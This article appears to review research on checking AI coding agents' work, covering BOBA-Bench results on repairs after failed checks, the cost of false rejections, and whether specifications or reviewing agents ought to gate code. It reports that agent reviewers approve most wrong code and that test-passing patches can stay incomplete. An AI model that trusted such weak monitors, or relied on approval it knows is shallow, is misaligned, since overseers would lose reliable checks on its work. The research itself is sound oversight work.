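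Repairs can also break working code. The share of chains in which at least one passing test began to fail rose by 3 to 9 percentage points, probably because the agent began each repair without the conversation in which it had written the code.

Naming the failing tests helped much more than repeating that something was wrong. The researchers have complete results for two models that made each repair in a new conversation:

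| Share of silent misses repaired | "Verification failed", once | "Verification failed", up to four times | Failing tests named, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 28.8% | 44.5% |
| GPT-6.1 | 12.6% | 14.4% | 37.1% |

An agent that has just tested its code and believes it is correct learns very little from being told again that the code is wrong. Naming the failed test shows it where to look. But repairs with named tests made other passing tests fail more often, in about 12% of rounds compared with 5% to 7% when the agent was told only that the code was wrong. It's therefore important to rerun all the tests after a repair.

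Repetition worked better when the agent kept its original conversation. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their misses after one bare message and 54% to 59% after eight, which still left more than 40% unrepaired. One message that named the tests worked about as well as three or four bare ones.

Cuadron and Gupta did not test descriptions in a user's own words, but "this credit note adds tax when it should subtract it" would probably help more than "the billing code is wrong". They also advise people to try a feature before asking for the next one. In runs that kept the original conversation, the next request failed 3% to 12% of the time after a successful repair and 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Some of that gap may exist because the cases the agents repaired were easier.

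### What false rejections cost

People sometimes report faults that don't exist, so the researchers also rejected correct work at random. They tested this on 100 chains with two models, and each agent kept one conversation throughout. A chain counted as complete only if all 20 requests passed, including any that the agent had repaired after a rejection.

| Correct submissions rejected | Chains completed, GPT-5.6 | Chains completed, GPT-6 Astra |
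|---|---|---|
| No outside check | 44% | 49% |
| None | 60% | 64% |
| 10% | 58% | 64% |
| 30% | 46% | 61% |
| 50% | 47% | 53% |

The occasional false rejection did little harm, because the agent's work still passed afterward in about 98% of cases. But false rejections add up over 20 requests, and when half of the correct submissions were rejected, the unnecessary repairs used about a third of all model calls.

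Wrongful rejections did more damage when each repair started in a new conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of the chains when half of its correct work was rejected, 76% when every rejection was justified, and 69% with no outside check. The share of chains in which a working test broke rose from 20% with no check to 44% when half of the correct work was rejected.

These results also suggest that if a strict reviewing agent sent the message instead, it would reject about half of the correct work, as in the worst case in the table, and miss 40% or more of the wrong work. By contrast, the check in this experiment caught every failure the tests could detect. Nobody has tested having a reviewing agent send the message, but doing so would probably lose most of the benefit.

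### Errors that no reading of the work can reveal

A better reviewer could in principle have caught most of the errors in BOBA-Bench, because the request usually contained enough information to identify them. The rounding rule is an exception, because the request was ambiguous and the code correctly implements one reading of it.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes two gaps that cause such errors. The requirement gap lies between what people want and what the requirements state. Only human judgement can close it, and someone has to be accountable for that judgement. The model gap lies between the real world and the picture of it that developers and tests rely on. Suppose A's tests use a simulated payment service that reports amounts in dollars, while the real one reports them in cents. The code would pass its tests, but both would use the wrong unit. Closing the model gap takes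 a realistic trial, which is often expensive.

Any test has both gaps too, because somebody wrote it from the same requirements and the same understanding of the world. BOBA-Bench, for example, measures whether code passes fixed tests, and Cuadron and Gupta say that this doesn't show whether the code is what a user wanted.

### Comparing outside checks

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | In the billing example |
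|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that others wrote | Broken behaviour that someone thought to test | Cases the tests leave out or get wrong | Three tests fail on credit notes |
| A written specification that can run as tests | Code that departs from an agreed rule | Rules that nobody wrote down | An agreed example gives $1.00 for three lines |
| Use in practice | Faults that nobody expected | Rare cases, and errors that users don't notice | A customer complains about a credit note |
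| A person's verdict | Whether the result is what that person wanted | Details the person doesn't look at | The customer sees a sample invoice and objects to 99 cents |

Tests are cheap to repeat. In BOBA-Bench, a run of the hidden tests cost about a tenth of a cent in computing time, not counting the work of writing them. But passing tests doesn't prove that a fix is complete. In *SecProbe* (2026), where agents repaired security vulnerabilities, an expert judged 8 of 100 patches that had passed the tests to be incomplete. A patch can block the attack used in a test but not similar ones.

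*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* gives an example from Django. A generated test failed on the original code and passed on the agent's patch, so it looked like good evidence for the patch. But the test covered only one of the required behaviours, and the patch failed the official tests. One broken case is enough to show that code is wrong, so a failure is usually better evidence than a pass, which can't rule out errors in other cases.

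A failed test shows a fault in the work only if the test is fair. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. So when work that an agent judged correct fails a test, someone should check the test against the request before asking for a fix.

Real use can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for, but it reveals them late. By the time a customer complains about a credit note, the company may have sent hundreds. An invoice that is one cent short may never draw a complaint. A team can limit the damage by releasing a change to a few customers first and comparing the new invoices with the old ones. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* also warns that a successful release doesn't prove the code correct.

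A person's verdict depends on what they are asked. The customer will probably just say yes if B asks them to approve the code, but they can see that the total is wrong if B sends them the three-line invoice with 99 cents of tax. Sending a sample works even if neither agent has noticed that the request is ambiguous, provided the sample includes a case where the two readings give different results. Samples with awkward amounts, refunds and several lines are more likely to include one.

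A team needs more than one number to compare checks. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) recommends recording how many wrong patches a check catches, how many correct ones it keeps, how many cases stay unresolved and how much the checking costs. Unresolved cases are easy to forget, but someone still has to decide what to do with them.

### Specifications or agents as the gate

Zietsman argues that teams should put specifications before agent review. Without an outside reference, a reviewing agent compares the code with itself instead of with what somebody wanted. The proposed remedy is to write rules as examples that a program can run. For the billing code, one might be:

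```
Given an invoice with three lines
And 33.4 cents of tax on each line
When the system totals the tax
Then the total is $1.00
```

Code that breaks such a rule can't pass, regardless of what tax information the model has. Agents would then review only what the examples can't cover, mainly the code's structure.

Zietsman's own experiments support a narrower claim. In one of them, Claude reviewed five functions without a specification. Each had a textbook error, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude found every error in all five runs. It had more trouble with business conventions. Five times out of five, it approved a function that used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points, each time with a warning about something else. The prepared examples caught every planted error in both experiments, but their author knew where the errors were, which someone writing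 an ordinary specification wouldn't know.

BOBA-Bench provides better evidence for keeping a specification that can run. In one comparison, the researchers left the tests from earlier requests in the project, where the agents could see and run them. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 then completed the next request 4 to 5 points more often. Some of this gain came from names and conventions in the tests that the next request relied on. Still, running such tests would have shown GPT-5.6 that its new labels in cleo broke the old ones.

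The results are much less encouraging if agents write the specification. When four models wrote tests from the written request alone, only 30% to 56% of their test suites passed on the developers' correct code. Requiring code to pass such tests would reject a lot of good work. In the billing example, it would also repeat A's misreading of the rounding rule. The written requests were also imperfect, even though three models had agreed that each one was specific enough. In hundreds of failures, a hidden test required more than the request did, or something different.

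Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues nearly the opposite, that agents can replace routine human inspection. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. When agents write the code, they produce more than people can read carefully, so human reviewers begin to approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus would have agents approve ordinary changes but leave people to decide on high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person.

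The paper makes a fair point about human inspection, since a tired person who skims 400 lines is a weak check, and BOBA-Bench doesn't compare its reviewers with people. But the paper contains no new experiment, and much of its evidence concerns how well agents write code, which is evidently a separate skill from reviewing it. In the BOBA-Bench chains, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 84% of the requests but, as a reviewer, accepted 77% of the wrong code.

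Monperrus acknowledges that agents can miss errors, and proposes that several independent agents must all approve a change. At the BOBA-Bench rates, this would help little even if reviewers made their mistakes independently, which they generally don't. If Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 both had to approve a change, they would let through 0.770 × 0.889 = 68% of the wrong code and reject about 10% of the correct code. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 would let through only 17% of the wrong code, but would also reject about 82% of the correct code.

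Monperrus's approval process also includes automatic tests and security scans, so it doesn't depend only on agents' opinions and is closer to Zietsman's than you'd expect from the titles. Monperrus and Zietsman both expect people to spend less time reading code and more time stating what they want. The evidence supports that change, as long as agent approval doesn't replace the outside check. For the billing project, going through a few awkward invoices with the customer for ten minutes would be more useful than reading the code for an hour.
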